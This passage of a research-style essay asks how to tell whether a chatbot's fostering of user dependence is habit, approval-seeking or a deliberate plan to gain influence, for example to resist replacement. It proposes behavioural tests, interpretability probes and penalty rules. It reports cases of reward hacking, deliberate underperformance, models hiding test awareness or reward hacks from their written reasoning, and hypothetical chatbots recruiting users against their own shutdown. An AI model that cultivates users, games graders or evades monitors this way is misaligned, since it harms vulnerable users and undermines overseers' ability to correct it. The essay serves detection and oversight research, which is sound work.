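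Redwood Research's argument could then also apply to chatbots with separate memories, since people would carry the text from one to another. But the posts don't show how much of the initiative came from the personas. A chatbot in a role-play follows its user's lead, and someone who already believes that it is conscious may ask it for a manifesto. Lopez reviewed accounts that stood out, so personas that nobody copied are largely missing from the sample. The review also doesn't test for selection, which would require comparing personas that ask to be copied with similar ones that don't and measuring which spread further.

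### How far researchers have observed planning

Targeting is well established in simulations, but Williams and colleagues did not test human users and gave no reward for anything beyond a short conversation. Reward-seeking has stronger support, because Højmark and colleagues found it in a commercial developer's training run. But they found it in programming tasks, and a first attempt to repeat the result on another model failed. The drift toward longer-term aims that Redwood Research describes is still a prediction.

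Krueger and colleagues observed selection for patience in simple artificial environments. Companies run week-long tests that could have the same effect, but the published accounts don't show whether any of them favored a version that gave up approval now for attachment later. The GPT-4o campaign shows that users can delay a model's retirement, but neither it nor Lopez's essay shows that attachment shaped later models or personas.

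None of this work shows a chatbot moving from a habit that makes people dependent to a plan for using them. The evidence is too weak to assume that a chatbot with the habit will start planning, but it does undermine the second view's assumption that a developer can classify a chatbot once and rely on the answer. The o3 model's response to its grader changed greatly within a single training run, so a chatbot that qualified for the exemption early in training might not qualify by the end.

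## Telling unplanned dependence from cultivated influence

A developer that wants to exempt habitual chatbots from a penalty must be able to recognize them and keep checking as training continues. It can look at how a chatbot behaves or at what happens inside the model. Behavior is easier to start with, because a tester only needs to talk to the chatbot and control its circumstances.

### Why one conversation cannot settle the matter

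Suppose a researcher has a transcript in which the chatbot tells the lonely man, "I'm always glad when you come back." Habit, a wish for a high rating and a plan to use him later would all produce that sentence, so neither this transcript nor a thousand similar ones would give her a reason to favor one explanation over the others.

If she asks the chatbot why it wrote the sentence, the answer may not be true. A chatbot that is planning to gain influence has a reason to lie, and one acting from habit may make up an explanation, since it has no record of what training rewarded.

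She would learn more from a situation in which the motives lead to different replies. Højmark and colleagues describe a simple example. A user asked a model from late in a training run for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained what looked like stray data about a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number, and answered 4. If the grader had rewarded odd numbers too, the answer would not have shown whether the model was trying to satisfy the user or the grader.

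Four tests apply the same idea to reliance. In the table, "approval-seeking chatbot" means a fitness-seeker that wants a high rating for its current reply.

| Situation | Habit | Approval-seeking | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reply earns more approval now, another more reliance later | Writes whatever resembles replies that scored well | Takes the approval | Gives up some approval |
| Two users differ only in how useful their help would be | Treats them alike | Treats them alike | Works harder on the useful one |
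| The developer is about to replace the chatbot | Carries on as before | Carries on as before | Calls on dependent users if that could help |
| Reliance can no longer bring any influence | Carries on as before | Carries on while users approve | Cuts back |

Habit and approval-seeking often lead to the same behavior here, so the tests mainly distinguish planning from the other two. The tests are extrapolations from related experiments that did not measure reliance.

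### Approval now or reliance later

Suppose the man asks for help with a letter to a friend he has lost touch with. A good letter would earn the chatbot immediate approval, but reviving the friendship would leave him less reliant on it. A chatbot that plans to keep him reliant might therefore write a weak letter or suggest that he wait. Researchers would have to simulate the man, because nobody should run this test on a real person.

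One bad letter proves little, since chatbots give poor help for many reasons. Researchers can learn more by testing whether the quality of the help changes with how much the friend could reduce the man's reliance on the chatbot. In one version the friend lives abroad and writes twice a year, and in another he lives next door and would visit every day. If the chatbot discourages the man in 5% of trials in both versions, his future reliance probably isn't affecting its choice. If the rate rises from 5% to 25% when the friend lives next door, something about the friend's closeness matters, and the researchers can then check whether it is the loss of reliance.

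A positive result can still come from habit. Week-long A/B tests can favor a chatbot that gives up immediate approval for later attachment, even if the chatbot predicts nothing. Such a habit should be strongest in familiar situations, so the researchers should also use requests unlike those in training. A fitness-seeker that wants a high score for a whole month of conversations would fail this test too, and the second view would count its behavior as cultivation.

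A negative result doesn't rule out planning either. Mallen, of Redwood Research, considers models that mostly seek a high score but also care slightly about long-term power. The weak motive is unlikely to outweigh a large immediate reward, but it could still affect choices between options that earn almost the same reward. The test should therefore include pairs of replies that earn equal approval and differ only in how much reliance they create.

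Krueger and colleagues ran the experiment closest to this test. Its learners gave up immediate reward, but they had no users to make dependent on them.

### Whom the chatbot makes reliant

The next test compares two users with the same needs and the same response to warmth. One is a baker, and the other tests new models for the chatbot's developer. If the chatbot is planning to avoid replacement, the tester's loyalty would help it much more than the baker's.

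The comparison needs a control, because a chatbot might have learned to write differently to technical people, who may rate replies differently. The control could be a third user who tests software for an unrelated company. If the chatbot treats both testers alike, its manner probably depends on their profession. If it is clingier only with its own developer's tester, planning becomes a better explanation.

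Williams and colleagues trained a model that learned to target vulnerable users. They varied how easily users could be won over, but not how useful those users would be to the model. Approval-seeking or a well-tuned habit would produce the same result, since easily led users give better ratings whatever their jobs.

A fuller experiment would vary both traits, with easily charmed and hard-to-charm users among both bakers and model testers. If the chatbot is only seeking approval, its behavior should depend on how easily the user is charmed and not on the user's employer. If it is planning, the employer should also affect its behavior, perhaps even when the tester is hard to win over and the extra effort lowers the chatbot's ratings.

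### When the developer plans a replacement

A chatbot that cultivates influence as part of a plan has to use it at some point, and the threat of replacement is an obvious time. In this test, the chatbot talks to simulated users, some of them very dependent on it, and then comes across a notice that its developer will retire it on Friday. The researchers record whether it mentions the retirement, which users it tells, and whether it asks them for anything.

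A plea alone would be weak evidence, because fiction is full of machines that beg not to be switched off, and a chatbot may be continuing a familiar story. Users may also invite the plea. If the man writes that he can't bear to lose the chatbot, a sympathetic reply can sound like a request for help.

The researchers can tell a scripted plea from a planned one by varying whether the plea could work. In one version, the developer will reconsider if enough users complain by Thursday. In the other, the decision is final, and the company has already sold the servers. Scripted pleas should appear about equally often in both versions, while planned pleas should appear mainly in the first and be directed mainly at the people most likely to act.

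A chatbot can also fail to call on anyone because it suspects a test. Staying silent would make sense for a chatbot that plans, since a developer that saw it recruiting users would retire it sooner. It might also expect a protest to backfire. Silence is therefore only slight evidence that the chatbot didn't cultivate dependence deliberately, unless the researchers can independently check whether it believed the notice.

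Real retirements are a poor substitute for this test. The #Keep4o campaign showed what users did when they lost a model, and Kirk and colleagues recorded how people behaved when told that their chatbot would shut down. Both are evidence of users' attachment, not of the model's attempts to use it.

### When reliance no longer pays

The most direct test is to remove the influence an AI could gain from users' reliance and see whether the behavior stops. If the behavior is a habit, it should continue, as the CoinRun agent's did.

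Since a capable model may not trust its prompt, researchers would need Højmark and colleagues' method, which trains two copies of a model on documents implying opposite facts. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a research agenda from the same project, proposes extending this method to change a model's beliefs about whether its graders have power over its long-term goals. If the model tries less hard to please its graders when it believes they lack this power, it was pleasing them for the sake of those goals.

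The same approach could work with users in place of graders. In the first copy's documents, the company keeps the models that users protest to save, and ignores what a model costs to run. In the second copy's documents, it keeps the cheapest models and ignores protests. Both sets would describe the same rating system, so that expected approval doesn't change. The measure would be:

*influence gap = rate of reliance-building replies when protests matter − rate when only cost matters*

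Suppose the first copy invites the man to return in 30% of its replies. A habitual chatbot's second copy would also do so in about 30%, so the gap would be about zero. An approval-seeking chatbot's gap should also be close to zero. A planning chatbot's second copy might invite him back in only 10% of its replies, a gap of 20 points. It might also write shorter replies, which cost less to produce.

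Both sets of documents have to discuss protests and costs equally often. Højmark and colleagues point out that teaching a model a single fact can change its behavior for other reasons. The model might infer that users want what the documents describe, or the documents might make one style of reply more prominent.

They also checked their method on models whose motives they partly knew. Redwood Research had trained two open models to get high scores by cheating. On one measure of coding style, the gap in favor of the grader was 86 points for the stronger model and 33 for the same model without the extra training. The weaker model's gap changed far less. The researchers also trained three models to flatter the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each model's largest gap was in favor of the party it had learned to flatter. All these checks concerned coding style,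 so the method might work less well for something as diffuse as warmth.

*11 open empirical problems* describes other weaknesses. The extra training creates a new model, which may differ from the original in unintended ways, for instance because the documents undid some of its safety training. A model trained on too few documents can answer questions about the new facts but doesn't recall them while working on a task, and one trained on too many starts to write in the style of the documents. Sometimes the model learns the wrong lesson. Researchers tried to teach Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, that some of its abilities would be removed if it scored too high on a benchmark. It sometimes concluded that this had already happened, and did badly on purpose because it thought it was no longer smart enough to do well.

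### Honest tests

Approval-seeking is still hard to tell from habit with the four tests. Mallen's honest tests, which offer a model a high reward for doing something that will get it retrained, might distinguish the two. In one version, a developer gives the model full control of its own training process inside an isolated container and sees whether it sets its reward to the maximum.

A developer might simulate an evening when the lonely man has plans for dinner with his sister. The developer would offer his chatbot the highest possible score for persuading him to cancel and keep talking, and would truthfully add that it will retrain any model that does so.

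| Chatbot | Likely response | What else would explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Habitual | Mostly ignores the offer | It did not understand the offer |
| Approval-seeking | Persuades him to cancel | It was following what looked like an instruction |
| Planning | Declines, to keep its cover | It does not want to harm him |

The developer can test the second alternative explanation by making the same request without a reward. If the chatbot complies equally often, it is obeying instructions rather than seeking a score. The third is much harder to test, because a planning chatbot and a decent one both decline. An honest test can therefore identify a chatbot that seeks approval, but it cannot rule out planning.

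It also works only if the chatbot believes the offer. A model might reasonably suspect that the developer will stop it before it collects the reward and train it not to accept such offers. Mallen suggests developers could build a reputation for honesty with their models or train models to trust such offers, but warns that both approaches may fail. If a developer trains directly on the results, a reward-seeker may learn only to disbelieve the next offer.

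As Redwood Research notes, the earlier problem of selecting for models that pass a test also applies here. If a developer tests ten misaligned models and discards the seven it catches, the remaining three are no better aligned.

Some planners might accept a different offer. Mallen observes that a modest role, such as reviewing code alongside other AIs, may be enough for a model seeking influence. The developer could guarantee the model that role in exchange for evidence of its goals. This would do little to persuade a planner whose goal requires much more influence than the developer can safely give.

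*Making deals with AIs* describes a small trial of a related idea, a bounty for models that reported their own misalignment. In the first round, the organizers accepted one report from Gemini 2.0 Flash and five from Gemini 2.5 Pro, two older Google models. The reports mentioned minor faults, such as producing biased content or making things up. Gemini 2.5 Pro also suggested that wanting the bounty might itself be a subtle form of scheming. Any model trained on text about the faults of AI systems can easily write such confessions, so they reveal less than an action that required the model to give something up. The trial shows that making an offer to a model is practical and that a bounty for self-criticism can elicit it.

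### What one result is worth

A short calculation shows how far a single test result should change the researcher's mind. The numbers are an illustration and not an estimate of how many chatbots plan. Suppose that before any test she gives a chatbot a 5% chance of cultivating influence. She then sees a result that half of all planning chatbots would produce, but only 5% of the others, so that it is ten times likelier under planning. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by that ratio:

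*odds after the test = (5 / 95) × 10 = 0.53*

Odds of 0.53 to 1 are a probability of about 34%. To check this with counts, suppose 50 of 1,000 chatbots are planning. About 25 of those 50 fail the test, and so do about 47 of the other 950. Of the roughly 72 that fail, about a third are planning.

So a striking result can still leave planning less likely than not. A second result of the same strength would raise the probability to about 84%, but only if the two tests can't go wrong for the same reason. If a tendency to imitate stories about desperate machines explains the chatbot's first plea to its users, it may well explain a similar plea later.

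She learns less from a clean result. If the chatbot doesn't produce the suspicious behavior, the probability of planning falls from 5% to about 2.7%. If planners usually recognize the test, she learns hardly anything from a clean result. Suppose only 10% of planners, instead of half, would produce the behavior. A suspicious result is then only twice as likely with planning as without it and raises the probability to about 9.5%, while a clean one lowers it to about 4.7%.

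The prior matters as much as the test. The original tenfold result raises a prior of 1% to 9% and a prior of 20% to 71%, so two researchers with different priors can agree on every observation and still disagree about the chatbot.

The ratio of ten is also invented, and a real one would be hard to obtain. Researchers would have to run the test on chatbots they know are planning and on others they know are not. They could train both kinds, but a chatbot trained to cultivate users may be easier to detect than one that developed the behavior on its own.

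### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they reply, which may make deliberate cultivation easier to detect. If a chatbot writes that the man would make a useful ally, a developer should take notice. The absence of such reasoning is weaker evidence that the dependence was unplanned. According to *11 open empirical problems*, a model might write about what its grader wants without writing why it wants to please the grader. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a Google safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), describes a small training run that put pressure on a model's written reasoning. Afterward, the share of reward hacks (ways of scoring well by cheating) that the model didn't mention had risen from 11.2% to 36.4%.

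Newer models may also need to write down less of their reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A model may be able to decide on one warm sentence without writing down any reasoning.

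### Reading activations

A language model processes text by computing long lists of numbers, called activations, that carry information from one step of the calculation to the next. Researchers can read these lists directly. To show that the chatbot was cultivating the man, they would need evidence that the model represents his reliance, that it forecasts future influence from that reliance, and that the forecast affects the reply.

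A probe is the simplest tool for finding a representation. Researchers collect activations from conversations they have already labeled, for example as involving a reliant or an independent user. They then fit a weight to each number in the list, so that a weighted sum separates the two groups:

*score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b*

Each *h* is one of the model's activations, each *w* is its weight, and *b* shifts the threshold. If three activations were 2, −1 and 0.5, with weights of 1, 0.5 and 2 and no shift, the score would be 2 − 0.5 + 1 = 2.5. A standard formula converts that into a probability of about 92% that the user is reliant. Real models have thousands of activations at each step, but the arithmetic is the same and takes so little compute that a probe can run on every conversation.

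Probes already detect some kinds of misconduct. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and that probes can detect in real time. Højmark and colleagues relay a related result from Anthropic, whose internal monitor found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes.

A probe for the man's reliance would probably succeed, but that would be little evidence of planning. Keeping track of whether someone is lonely helps a chatbot predict what he will write and what he needs. Even a chatbot trying to make him less reliant would have to represent how reliant he was. A probe also shows only that the information is present in the model, not that the model uses it.

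A forecast of future influence would be much stronger evidence of deliberate cultivation, because neither habit nor approval-seeking requires the model to represent that the man would oppose its replacement. But a probe for such a forecast is harder to train than one for reward hacking, because training requires labeled examples. Researchers can label reward hacking by checking whether a program cheats, but to label planned influence they would first have to know which conversations involved a plan, which is what they hoped to learn from the probe.

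Researchers could create examples by training a model to cultivate users, but a probe trained on those examples might learn to detect that artificial model instead of planning in general. They could also train a probe on conversations in which a model openly predicts that people will support or oppose something, then check whether the probe responds when the chatbot comforts the man. A response would suggest that the chatbot was making a similar prediction without stating it, though the probe could also be reacting to a shared topic, such as loyalty.

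### Turning activations into text

A newer tool doesn't require researchers to know in advance what they are looking for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models as a pair. Both start as copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone:

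*activation → description → rebuilt activation*

Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The activation is harder to rebuild from a description that leaves out important information, so the descriptions should come to contain what the activation contains. In the team's tests, the descriptions became more informative over training for all three Claude models studied. They could include facts about the user that the model had inferred from context, such as his occupation. This matters for comparing the baker with the model tester, because a chatbot can favor useful people only if it notices who they are.

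For the warm sentence, a description such as "user is lonely, a friendly closing fits here" would be compatible with habit, while "user would object if the company replaced this model" would suggest a forecast of the user's reaction. Unlike a probe, the tool could find a motive that nobody had thought to look for.

However, the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being readable or true. A plausible sentence may help rebuild an activation for reasons largely unrelated to its literal meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings with other methods, and anyone who found a damning description of the lonely man's chatbot would need to do the same.

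### From a representation to a cause

Even a genuine forecast might not affect the reply. If the man has told the chatbot that he would protest its retirement, it could forecast his protest and still write the warm sentence out of habit. To establish a causal link, researchers have to change the forecast and see whether the reply changes.

One way to do this is with a steering vector, the tool that Kirk and colleagues used to make their chatbots warmer or colder:

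*new activation = old activation + λ × v*

Here *v* is the vector, a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to some trait, and λ is the dose, not the weight of a power penalty. Kirk and colleagues derived their vector from about 10,000 prompts. They checked with 297 volunteers that a larger dose made the model seem steadily more relationship-seeking without making it less coherent.

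To test for planning, researchers would subtract the direction for the forecast "this user's support will be useful later" from the model's activations, leave its warmth unchanged, and count how often the chatbot still invited the man to return. A drop from 30% to 10% would mean the forecast was probably one of the causes of the invitations, and no change would mean it probably wasn't.

It is hard to find a direction that represents only future support. Kirk and colleagues' vector for warmth also changed how sycophantic the model was. Subtracting a vector for future support might similarly change the model's trust in the man or its general optimism, and either change could make its replies less inviting. *11 open empirical problems* doubts whether researchers can yet make a vector for a belief as specific as "one authority wants honesty while another wants the task finished". It also warns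 that a model may notice and question information that researchers insert. As a check, the researchers could subtract unrelated directions of the same size and confirm that the invitations continue.

In principle, the text tool might allow a more precise intervention. A researcher could delete the phrase about the man's future support from a description, have the second model rebuild the activation from the edited text, and put the result back into the chatbot. This depends on the second model changing nothing else in the activation, which she would have to verify.

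### What audits have found so far

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their tool in Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. If a chatbot passes the replacement test and the tool finds no sign that it doubted the notice, the pass is stronger evidence. If the tool shows that the chatbot recognized the test, the researchers should discard the result or write a more realistic scenario.

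The team also tested the tool on a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a model that researchers have deliberately misaligned. Agents with the tool did better than those without it, and could succeed even without the data used to misalign the model. This matters for outsiders, who rarely see a commercial chatbot's training data, although they would still need access to its activations. The team has released its code and versions of the tool trained for popular open models, so independent researchers could look for forecasts of influence in those models.

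The benchmark probably makes the task easier than it is in practice. Someone had given the model a definite fault, so there was something to find. An investigator of the lonely man's chatbot wouldn't know whether there was a plan, and could search for a long time without being able to rule one out.

Investigators have also started to ask about motives after real incidents. Lindsey says inquiries into misbehavior by Claude and other systems often depend on what the model was "thinking" or what in its situation drove the decision, so his team at Anthropic now gives less priority to fully explaining how neural networks work and more to uses that can improve safety within about 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

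Anthropic already monitors models with tools that translate their activations into text, but Lindsey judges that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. *Technical primer* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, also cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood. A developer that exempted a chatbot from a penalty only because such a tool had found no plan would be using the tool as its primary line of defense.

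### If there is no sharp line

All of these methods assume that there is a fact about whether the chatbot deliberately cultivated the dependence. The earlier objection to the second view was that a chatbot's aims may depend on how we describe it. Even if we agree on a description, its motives may not fit neatly into one category.

One reason is that a plan can turn into a habit. Mallen notes that a system can act as though it wants something without reasoning about it each time, because it has stored the conclusions. Suppose a model once worked out that attached users help it to stay in service, wrote warm sentences for that reason, and training then reinforced them. Later it might write such sentences without predicting their effect. A search of its activations would then find only a habit, even though a plan produced it. Mallen also describes how a schemer could "forget" why it wanted to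 stay in service and keep seeking this for its own sake.

A chatbot can also misunderstand its job. Mallen gives the example of an AI that sees itself as a helpful assistant but has come to believe, through training, that users want whatever earns a reward. Such a chatbot might sincerely think that the man wants to be asked to return. It would behave much like an approval-seeker, but might stop if someone convinced it that he didn't want this.

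Finally, motives can mix. *11 open empirical problems* suggests there is probably a continuous range between pleasing a grader for its own sake and doing so as a means to something else, and that current models are likely closer to the first. Similarly, a chatbot might write a single sentence partly out of habit and partly because it expects the man to be useful.

The reply is that a causal test doesn't need a sharp line. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as how sensitive a model's behavior is to its beliefs about the grader, which is a matter of degree from the outset. The influence gap can work the same way. Dividing it by the rate of reliance-building replies when protests matter gives the share of those replies that depends on the expected influence:

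*share that depends on influence = (rate when protests matter − rate when only cost matters) / rate when protests matter*

The share is 20% if the rates are 30% and 24%, and 80% if they are 30% and 6%. Calculating it doesn't require deciding whether the chatbot "really" has a plan. If a plan has become a habit, the share will be close to zero, which accurately describes how the chatbot behaves now but not how it came to behave that way.

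However, an average can hide differences in how a chatbot treats different users. A share of 20% could come from a chatbot that is slightly strategic with everyone, or from one that is wholly strategic with a fifth of its users and acts out of habit with the rest. The second could be much more dangerous if that fifth includes the people who decide whether to replace it. Researchers would therefore need to report the share separately for different kinds of user, which would require many more conversations.

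The scale also needs calibration. *11 open empirical problems* points out that each model trained to have a known motive has so far shown only whether the method detected that motive. It calls for test models whose motive researchers can strengthen or weaken by a known amount. Researchers could then check whether a chatbot built to be twice as strategic scores twice as high. Until they have such models, they might be able to rank two chatbots but couldn't say how much planning a score of 20% represents.

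## Setting a penalty when intent is uncertain

A developer has to set a power penalty before anyone can reliably tell whether its chatbot is deliberately cultivating the lonely man's dependence. The developer could follow one of three rules. A uniform rule, based on the first view, penalizes a given amount of dependence equally, whatever produced it. An intent-only rule, based on the second view, penalizes dependence only when tests point to cultivation. A graded rule sets a base penalty for all dependence and raises it as the evidence of cultivation grows.

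### How criminal law treats intent

Legislators face a similar choice when they define crimes. The casebook chapter *Strict Liability* explains that most serious crimes require a "guilty mind", but strict liability crimes do not. Strict liability punishes some people who took every care, while requiring intent lets some culprits go free because prosecutors can't prove what they were thinking. Similarly, a uniform rule would penalize a chatbot whose users rely on it happily and harmlessly, and an intent-only rule would exempt a chatbot that hid its plan to make users dependent.

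American law generally favors requiring a guilty mind. The Model Penal Code, a model statute that many states have drawn on, normally requires that a person acted purposely, knowingly, recklessly or negligently. It also grades killings by state of mind, much as a graded rule would grade dependence. But lawmakers have "wide latitude" to leave intent out, according to a 1957 Supreme Court decision quoted in Smith's *Strict Liability Crimes*. *Mens Rea*, a Congressional Research Service overview, describes a class of "public welfare" offenses that may require no guilty mind at all. To decide whether a statute creates such an offense, courts may consider whether it aims to punish wrongdoing or protect the public, how easily a defendant could learn the relevant facts, and how severe the penalties are.

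By these standards, a power penalty looks more like a public welfare rule than a criminal punishment. It is meant to protect people, and it lowers a score rather than sending anyone to prison. When the penalty is mistaken, users lose help they would have valued.

Legal scholars disagree about how far to look for intent in AI. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that AI systems of the time lacked humanlike intentions. Liability that depended on intent might therefore exempt the use of AI, so they recommend objective standards of conduct. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, point to experiments in which AI agents persisted in goals and formed strategies. They propose weighing several factors to decide when the law should treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, and apply this approach to wrongful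 death claims against a chatbot company. Neither proposal concerns penalties in training, but Ayres and Balkin's reasoning favors a uniform rule, while Gervais and Nay's leaves room for a graded one.

### When a penalty is worth its mistakes

The choice of rule also depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose, purely for illustration, that penalizing harmless dependence costs 1 unit and missing cultivated influence costs *r* units. If *q* is the probability that a chatbot is cultivating its users, a penalty pays when *q × r* is greater than 1 − *q*, which is the same as

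*q > 1 / (1 + r)*

If missing cultivated influence is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 in 51, or about 2%. If it is twice as bad, the threshold is 1 in 3, or about 33%.

The cost ratio also determines whether a test for intent can change the decision. In the earlier example, the researcher's probability of cultivation started at 5%, and a suspicious result raised it to 34% while a clean one lowered it to 2.7%. At a ratio of 50, all three figures are above the threshold, so the developer should penalize the chatbot whatever the test finds. A second, independent clean result would lower the probability to 1.4% and reverse the decision. But if most planners recognize the test, so that only 10% of planners fail it, reversing the decision would take 18 independent clean results. At a ratio of 2, a single test is enough to decide, because the probability is just above the threshold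 after a suspicious result and far below it after a clean one.

The ratio could plausibly be high for a model with millions of users, or one whose users include the people who will decide whether to replace it, because influence built on purpose may be hard to undo. It could plausibly be low for a small companion app that its developer could shut down next week even if users objected.

So far the calculation has assumed that unplanned dependence does no harm. If it costs *u* units on average when the developer leaves it alone, the threshold becomes

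*q > (1 − u) / (1 − u + r)*

Suppose a quarter of the people who become dependent on a habitual chatbot lose something worth 2 units, so that *u* is 0.5. The threshold then falls from 2% to 1% at a ratio of 50, and from 33% to 20% at a ratio of 2. If *u* reaches 1, the threshold is zero, and the penalty is worthwhile even if the developer is certain that nothing in the chatbot is planning.

### How large the penalty should be

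A developer can also vary the size of the penalty. Let *x* be its strength, from 0 to 1, and suppose that it removes a share *x* of the dependence. Suppose too that the cost in lost help is *x²*. That makes a mild penalty cheap, because it mostly removes clinging phrases that few people would miss, while a heavy one cuts into useful help. For simplicity, the calculation ignores help lost from chatbots that really are planning. The strength that minimizes the expected cost is then

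*x = u/2 + (r/2) × odds of cultivation*

up to a maximum of 1. This is a graded rule. The base penalty, *u/2*, reflects the harm that unplanned dependence does, and the rest rises with the evidence of cultivation.

The table compares the total loss under each rule across 1,000 chatbots, 50 of which are planning. As in the earlier example, the test flags half of the planners and 5% of the others. The harm from unplanned dependence, *u*, is 0.5.

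| Rule | Cost if *r* = 2 | Cost if *r* = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 575 | 2,975 |
| Uniform, at full strength | 950 | 950 |
| Intent-only, at full strength | 549 | 1,749 |
| Graded | 477 | 947 |

The graded rule necessarily has the lowest cost here, because its formula minimizes these costs. But it gains surprisingly little from the evidence of intent. At a ratio of 50, it is barely better than a uniform penalty at full strength. At a ratio of 2, a uniform penalty at about 30% strength would cost 488, only slightly more than the graded rule. With a test this weak, getting the size of the penalty right matters much more than adjusting it for each chatbot. A test that caught 90% of planners and wrongly flagged only 1% of the others would lower the graded rule's cost to 428 at a ratio of 2 and 592 at a ratio of 50.

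The table also leaves out concealment. Under the intent-only rule, a planning chatbot that hides its plan and passes the test avoids the whole penalty. Under the graded rule with a ratio of 2, passing lowers the penalty's strength from 78% to 28%, half the reduction it gets under the intent-only rule. With a ratio of 50, passing lowers it only from 100% to 94%.

### Planning for the system's own failure

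Some designs avoid the question of intent. Heitzig and Potham's measure of human power can allow people's abilities to erode if the system expects to remain available. In a short appendix, they suggest two ways to prevent this, both by changing what the system assumes about its own future.

The simpler one is to assume a small chance, at every step, that the system will stop working. This chance, δ, has to be greater than 1 − γ, where γ is the system's discount factor, so that failure is likely to come within the period the system cares about. If the failure is permanent, then

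*share of the discounted future without the system = γδ / (1 − γ + γδ)*

With γ at 0.99 and δ at the minimum of 1%, the share of time without the system is 0.0099 / 0.0199, or about half. The user in the earlier example rises from 6 bits of power to 8 but would fall to 5 if she lost the system. A plain average of her power still favors a system that erodes her abilities, because the share is below the limit of two-thirds. Extra weight on low points reduces the limit to 43%, so the same assumption would lead the system to reject the erosion.

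The other suggestion is to assume a small chance that the system will become corrupted and from then on work to reduce human power. In a variant, it starts acting at random instead. A system that plans for its own corruption has a reason not to leave 200 people ready to do whatever it asks, since they would also obey the corrupted version. The assumption covers the case of an intruder taking over a trusted chatbot, which the second view handled badly. It probably also gives the system a reason to keep its pause button working.

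Both suggestions can be applied without determining why people became dependent. They do require a system that consults a model of the world before it acts, and that model must predict fairly well how people would cope without the system.

### Penalizing a departure from a baseline

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, added a penalty to training. They worried that a recommender trained for long-term engagement would change what people like, because some tastes are easier to satisfy than others. Since they could not say which changes were bad, they chose two baselines that seemed fairly safe, the user's initial tastes and the tastes the user would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

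They trained the recommender to choose items that would appeal to all three versions of the user:

*score = appeal to the user now + appeal to the user at the start + appeal to the user after random recommendations*

A recommender that changes a user's tastes substantially does well on the first term and badly on the other two. The table gives results for simulated users.

| Appeal of the chosen items to | Short-sighted, no penalty | Long-term, no penalty | Long-term, with penalty |
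|---|---|---|---|
| The user now | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| The user at the start | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| The user after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The penalty raised the long-term recommender's total from about 6 to 16. It also cut engagement by about 30%, which is a lot for a company to give up. Even the short-sighted recommender, which optimized only for the next choice, moved people's tastes in the same direction as the long-term one, though less far. A rule based only on intent would not have counted that shift.

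A chatbot's developer could similarly compare the lonely man's reliance after a month with what it would have been after a month with a plainer chatbot. This rule would be uniform because it ignores motive, but it would share the weaknesses of Carroll and colleagues' penalty. They acknowledge that their baselines leave out many harmless changes, so the penalty discourages some safe behavior, and they tested it only in a simulation designed to reward manipulation. A baseline can also be bad for the user. If the man would grow lonelier every month without the chatbot, his condition without it is a poor standard for how he ought to be.

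### Turner's check on purpose

Intent verification adds a kind of test for purpose to an impact measure. Turner proposed it in *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018), alongside an early version of attainable utility preservation, because an agent penalized for impact has a reason to cheat. The agent might delay an effect until the penalty no longer applies, hide its actions so that people don't react, or arrange in advance for something to cancel a later penalty. A chatbot could cheat in the same ways, for example by fostering an attachment that becomes strong only after the developer stops measuring it.

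Turner reasons that such tricks don't advance the agent's official goal, so the check compares each action with doing nothing. If the action doesn't make the goal more attainable, it incurs a penalty large enough that the agent will never choose it. The check works only for small actions, because a larger one such as "go to the store and buy food" could include a trick along the way. For larger actions, Turner suggests allowing only what an agent pursuing nothing but the goal would do, and stopping when the impact becomes too great.

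Readers of the post soon found problems. If a paperclip takes five steps to make, the first step may produce nothing if the agent then turns to something else, so a strict check might forbid the agent to start. The check might also reject an action that could equally well wait until tomorrow. The fallback for larger actions can be too lax, because the best plan for almost any goal could begin with seizing resources. An agent might also pass the check by adding a little real help to a harmful action. Turner preferred a check that was too strict to one that was too lax, and left open whether the simple version was enough. A critic replied that it is easy to make a filter safe by blocking everything, and that the hard part is letting useful actions through without the harmful ones.

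Whether a chatbot passes the check depends largely on its official goal. If the goal is return visits, making the man reliant passes, because it brings him back. If the goal is to help him write a letter, "I'm always glad when you come back" fails, whether the chatbot wrote it from habit or as part of a plan. Despite its name, the check tests whether an action serves the goal, not why the agent chose it. It could catch a planner that gives up approval to gain an ally, but not one whose cultivation also scores well.

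### Restraining plans and restraining habits

Turner's agent and Heitzig and Potham's system both use their measures to compare possible actions before choosing one. This can restrain the planning chatbot, if it actually plans by the measure its designers gave it, but not the habitual chatbot, which writes the warm sentence without comparing consequences.

A penalty in the training reward can weaken the habit. In the earlier toy example, the inviting style earned 12% approval and the plain style 10%, and the inviting style grew from 10% of replies to 81% in 20 rounds. Suppose the reward now subtracts 3 percentage points for the extra reliance that the inviting style causes. The inviting style then scores 9 and the plain style 10, so the ratio of inviting to plain replies falls by a tenth each round. After 20 rounds, the inviting style makes up about 1.3% of replies.

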